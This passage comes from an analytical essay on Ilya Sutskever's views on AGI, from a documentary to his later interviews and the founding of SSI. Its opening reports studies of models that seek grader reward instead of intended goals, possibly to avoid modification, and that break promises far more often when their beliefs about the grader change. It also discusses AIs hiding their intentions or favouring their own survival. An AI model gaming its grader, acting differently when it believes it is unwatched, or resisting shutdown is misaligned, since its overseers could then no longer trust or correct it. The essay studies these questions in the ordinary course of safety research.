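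This is good evidence that training can produce an aim that developers did not intend, which supports the first premise of Sutskever's argument. But the aim was a high score, and an AI that cared only about its score would let people switch it off if the grader rewarded that. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead seek approval in order to protect something else, for instance to avoid being modified. Their method cannot distinguish this from seeking a high score for its own sake, so they have not found self-preservation, though they cannot rule it out.

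The result may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a training-course project on one model family, so it limits the claim more than it refutes it.

A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* gives some reason to expect reward-seeking to spread, because more diverse training makes it more likely in the model. On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Researchers could use it to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Diverse training probably encourages survival-seeking less than reward-seeking, because almost every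 training task has a grader, while very few give a model any chance to avoid being switched off. That could change if developers train agents on long projects in which they lose the reward if interrupted.

### What "programme" can mean

Sutskever's advice to programme the first AGIs correctly seems at odds with his own account of machine learning. In the 2023 short, he compares it to evolution, in which a simple process of mutation and selection produces bodies that nobody fully understands. A learning algorithm is also a "very simple rule". It repeatedly moves information from data into a model until the model is so complex that "we don't really know exactly how it works", so nobody can directly programme it to care about people.

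So "programme" has to mean choosing the data and rewards, then testing the result. This can work, since OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved a model's behaviour more broadly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker ones on others, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for newer models.

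Testing is the harder part because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that wants to do what its developers intend and a model that wants a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Their experiment also gives a reason to take "beliefs" in Sutskever's sentence as seriously as "desires", because good behaviour that depends on a belief about who is grading could disappear when that belief changes. When they changed only what the late version of o3 believed about its grader and its developers, its rate of broken promises went from 9% to 87%.

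### The highway

In the highway comparison, which he makes in both films, Sutskever says that humans have "a lot of affection" for animals but build the road anyway. The danger is therefore not limited to an indifferent AGI, since one that was mildly fond of us could do the same. This explains why he wants an AGI that will "care deeply for humans". Its concern for us has to be strong enough to outweigh its other goals when they conflict.

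The comparison with animals holds if one side has far more power and the other has no say. It fails because people can design an AGI, choose what it learns and test it before deploying it, whereas animals did none of this with humans. AI also learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it should at least know what we object to, while road builders may not know what animals object to. Sutskever would probably accept this, since he says "by default" and sees good design as the way to avoid that default. How reassuring the difference is depends on how well the designers can control the result.

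People do sometimes build tunnels and bridges for wildlife, and some laws protect habitats from roads. Even weak concern can help animals a good deal when helping them requires little sacrifice. But the animals still depend on our goodwill, which should worry people more than any other part of the comparison.

### Why the first ones?

Hendrycks expects many AIs to improve and spread gradually, instead of one leaping ahead of the rest. If so, it is not obvious why the first AGIs should be decisive. Hendrycks's example of evolution outside biology is the web browser, a market that Internet Explorer dominated before disappearing.

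Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. If selection is that strong, programming the first AGIs correctly only delays the point at which less altruistic ones prevail. If the first AGI is instead so dominant that it has no competitors, this selection doesn't occur. Sutskever's argument needs a situation between these two, where rivals exist but the early systems have a lasting influence on later ones.

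Flaws in the first AGIs could pass to later systems if AGIs design their successors or developers build new systems from old ones. Early systems with good values could also help people detect and restrain bad ones. In the 2019 feature, Sutskever says that OpenAI wants to "steer their initial conditions", which fits this reading. He also speaks of the first "AGIs" in the plural, and the claim that their beliefs and desires will matter is more believable about a first generation than about a single first machine.

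### The race and the avalanche

A race between developers makes the problem worse even if natural selection plays no part. It leaves them less time to find out whether a model is honest or only does what its grader rewards, and the Højmark experiment suggests that finding out takes work. Domestication also depends on this kind of checking, since breeders have to examine the animals they select.

In both films, Sutskever compares AGI development to an avalanche, a "huge unstoppable force." This fits awkwardly with his call for countries to cooperate, since cooperation couldn't stop such a force. Perhaps he meant that countries could still influence how it starts. Another speaker in the 2019 feature doubts even this, saying military powers will ignore any regulation for fear of falling behind.

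In its Charter, published in April 2018 while Schei was still filming, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously, and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The films raise the same worry, but the Charter's remedy is narrower because it binds only OpenAI, which would itself judge whether a rival qualified, and does not involve governments.

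Emails from 2017, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, show that Sutskever also worried about who would control the first AGI. That September, he and Greg Brockman objected to a plan for a new company structure because it could give Musk sole control. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind might create. Even an AGI aligned with its owner would be a disaster if it served only one man.

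A joint project between countries could address both worries, and Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could hold back natural selection by reducing competition. But a joint project would also concentrate the technology in one place. Even without a race, the danger of dictatorship would remain unless each country could check what the others were doing and had a real say over the system's goals.

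## How do his later positions compare?

Sutskever still thinks the first very powerful AIs must care about others. But he no longer expects bigger computers alone to produce such AIs, and he now supports finding ways to slow a technology he once compared to an avalanche. His career is harder to reconcile with the film, because he called for countries to build AGI together but later left OpenAI and founded a rival company.

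### From OpenAI to Safe Superintelligence

On Lex Fridman's podcast in May 2020, Sutskever imagined an AGI as a chief executive and humanity as the board, which could always fire the AGI by resetting it. He was confident that designers could give an AGI a deep drive to help humans flourish, much as parents want to help their children.

He sounded more cautious in March 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how hard alignment would be. Sutskever said that researchers had good ideas for aligning the models of the time, but that nobody should underestimate the difficulty of aligning models smarter than people, which might misrepresent their own intentions. He expected to need several kinds of checks at once, including a small, well-understood neural network that would study a large one.

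In July 2023, OpenAI put Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike in charge of a team called Superalignment, which was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team had four years and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then run many copies. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both men had left.

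In October 2023, Sutskever told *MIT Technology Review* that he wanted such machines to feel towards people as parents feel towards their children, which he called the "gold standard". Three weeks later, he voted to dismiss Sam Altman. On 11 May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had been thinking about the dismissal for at least a year and had gathered evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

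Sutskever soon supported Altman's return to try to save the company, Fortune (2026) reported from the trial. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) presents the quarrel as ideological, with Sutskever wanting slower and safer development, but his reported testimony was mostly about Altman's honesty and management. The jury rejected Musk's claims later that month, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

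In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024) and no product before superintelligence. In GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever explains that by "safe" he meant nuclear safety, not the content moderation that internet companies call "trust and safety".

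He has made few public appearances since. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, he said that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, would end because there is only one internet to learn from. In June 2025, he told graduates at the University of Toronto that AI would one day do everything people can do, because the brain is a biological computer. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*, called that prediction "staggering", although Sutskever had said much the same in the film. He gave his fullest recent account in November 2025, when he spoke to Patel again in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

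### Timing

Patel asked in that interview when there would be a system that could learn as well as a human and, as a result, become superhuman. Sutskever answered "like 5 to 20" years, or between 2030 and 2045. His range in the 2019 feature, "10 or 15 years", ended in 2034 at the latest, but it was for dramatically more intelligent systems, which have already arrived. The two ranges therefore don't show that he pushed AGI back by a decade.

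The Superalignment announcement is a better comparison. In it, he and Leike wrote that superintelligence could arrive this decade. By November 2025, his earliest date was the end of the decade, so he had probably become somewhat more cautious. The evidence is thin, because the announcement described only a possibility and he did not explain the later range. In March 2023, he refused to give Patel any number, partly because optimistic people who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take.

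His definition of AGI has changed even more than his dates. In the film, he described an AGI as doing any job better than a person. In March 2023, he said that the average college undergraduate was an AGI. In November 2025, he said that a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go.

He described SSI's goal then as something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Such a learner could exist well before a machine that has mastered every job, so the range of 5 to 20 years is not quite a forecast of the AGI described in the film either.

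### Bigger computers or new ideas

In the film, Sutskever expected computers for neural networks to become perhaps 100,000 times faster. By November 2025, he doubted that even a hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could rely on more data and computing power to improve their models. He said AI was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

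His reason was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and another who does very well after only 100. He thought the second would probably have the better career, and said today's models resemble the first. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk easily, he argued, but it had no time to prepare them for mathematics or coding. He concluded that humans have a better method of learning.

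This is a smaller change than it seems. In March 2023, he already thought that the existing approach would go very far but would not be the final form of AGI, and that training data would eventually run out. In 2025, he still said that AI running on a continent-sized cluster of computers could be very powerful, an idea similar to the film's huge data centres. When people took the interview to mean that scaling was over, he wrote on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would be missing. The Decoder (2025) described this as walking back his comments, but he had told Patel much the same.

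A year later, the evidence fits both parts of that view. Progress has continued, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed, but the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. Sutskever had foreseen this kind of problem in March 2023, when he said that if AI had disappointed economically by 2030, which he thought unlikely, it would be because people still had to double-check everything.

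Critics have fairly complained that Sutskever gives timelines without saying how anyone would build AGI. He told Patel that "we don't know how to build" the crucial thing. When Patel asked how machines could learn as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. A company has good reasons to keep its ideas secret, but outsiders then have no way to judge the forecast.

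He does not appear to have answered these critics directly. In the interview he argued that people learn this way, which proves it can be done. That is a good reason to think such a machine is possible, but no reason to expect it in 5 years rather than 50. He also conceded that human neurons may do more computing than we think, which could make the task harder.

He has hinted at what the missing idea might be. He told Patel about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever suggested that emotions work like a value function, which tells a learner how well it is doing before the task is over. The case is weak evidence, because the damage may have affected more than the man's emotions. In July 2026, Sutskever said that SSI was studying "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's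 *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

Nvidia's investment that month included access to enough of its new Vera Rubin systems to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement by NVIDIA (2026). So he still believes in scaling, once there is a new idea to scale. Eight months earlier, he had told Patel that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and anyone else that its approach was correct, and the new deal may mean that SSI is now convinced.

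Nvidia invested in SSI after seeing its secret research, and this counts modestly in Sutskever's favour. But Nvidia also sells chips, and Globes, which puts the investment at about $5 billion, expects SSI to repay it by buying them. SSI had raised more than $7 billion by late July without releasing a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

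In August, several investors suggested that this was about to change. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another backer, then announced that he had access to a new model he did not name and called it the most important release of the year.

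Globes reported speculation that the model could update its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, while reading a document. That would be a step towards the learner Sutskever had described to Patel. But he said nothing himself, and SSI does not appear to have released a model by early December 2026.

### Whom AI should care about

In both films, Sutskever wants an AGI that will "care deeply for humans". In November 2025, he proposed an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning any being that can feel. He argued this might be easier to build because the AI would be sentient itself. People seem to understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, and he thinks this is where human empathy for animals comes from. An AI might develop a similar concern for us.

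The argument has several weak points. Sutskever gave no reason to think the AI would be sentient. It is also possible to understand people without caring about them, as con artists do. Patel objected that there could eventually be trillions of AIs, making humans a tiny fraction of the beings such a system cared about. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best one, and asked only that companies consider it. He also warned that a sufficiently powerful system might pursue even a sensible aim so single-mindedly that people would dislike the results.

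In 2025, Sutskever offered people's affection for animals as a reason for hope, though he admitted that some might say there is not enough of it. His own highway comparison is an even better objection, because he had used it to warn against an AI that felt about humans as humans feel about animals.

Parents' love for their children is a better model, because it is often strong enough to override their other plans, but nobody knows how to give it to a machine. Sutskever told Patel that he found it mysterious how evolution makes people care about something as abstract as social standing. Genes can link pleasure to a smell, but the body has no sensor for reputation. He had wondered whether evolution does this by targeting a fixed location in the brain, but rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half.

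Sutskever's claim about the first AGIs has barely changed. He said that if the "first N" very powerful systems care for humanity or sentient life, things could go well "at least for quite some time". He was less hopeful about what comes later. Each person might have an AI that earns money and argues politically on their behalf, but people who only read its reports would no longer take part in running the world. His alternative was that people become part AI through brain implants, a solution he said he did not like. In March 2023, he had called becoming part AI "very tempting".

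### Rivals and countries

Sutskever's founding of SSI is hard to square with his call in the film for countries to build AGI together. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), the company promised to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever defends this approach by arguing that a company with no products can ignore the market and avoid difficult trade-offs. That may protect SSI from market pressure, but every other developer still has one more competitor to worry about. SSI may not be fully protected either, since Globes reports that its investors are thought to be pressing him to show progress towards a launch.

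After the board dismissed Altman, its remaining members discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have reduced the number of competitors and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company, according to Reuters.

By November 2025, he was less committed to waiting until superintelligence to release anything. He told Patel that he thought it more important than before to release AI gradually, because even most people who work on it cannot imagine what future systems will be like until they see them. He predicted that once AI feels powerful, companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety, governments and the public will want to act, and fierce competitors will work together. He saw a collaboration between OpenAI and Anthropic as a first small step. He also said it would help to cap the power of the most powerful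 superintelligence, though he was not sure how to do so.

Part of this prediction has begun to come true. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Sutskever supported developing such tools in a comment published with the statement.

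On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence can get, with safeguards required before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, he said Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve its alignment. This looks like the caution Sutskever expected, but a proposal and one company's delay do not yet amount to cooperation between rivals.

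Altman's limits closely resemble the cap that Sutskever wished for a year earlier. Sutskever does not appear to have commented on them or on Amodei's speed limit, so his support for the July statement is the best guide to his current view. The statement calls for an international effort to control the pace of AI, while the effort he called for in the film was to build AGI together.

### What he has stopped saying

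In his later interviews, Sutskever seems to have dropped the warning that natural selection will favour AIs that put their own survival first. He discussed evolution at length with Patel in 2025, but mostly as a guide to how people learn and acquire their desires. He also seems to have dropped the forecast that solar panels and data centres will cover the Earth.

His remarks on government have changed too. In the film, he said AI could create dictatorships that last forever. In 2025, he told Patel that political structures eventually stop functioning. He was describing what might follow a good outcome, so he may still fear permanent dictatorship if AI turns out badly.

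Sutskever has also moderated his promise that AI will solve all of today's problems. In March 2023, he said he would find it very unexciting if governments simply followed an AGI's advice on how to run society. He preferred a world in which people remain free to make their own mistakes, with the AGI as "a base safety net".
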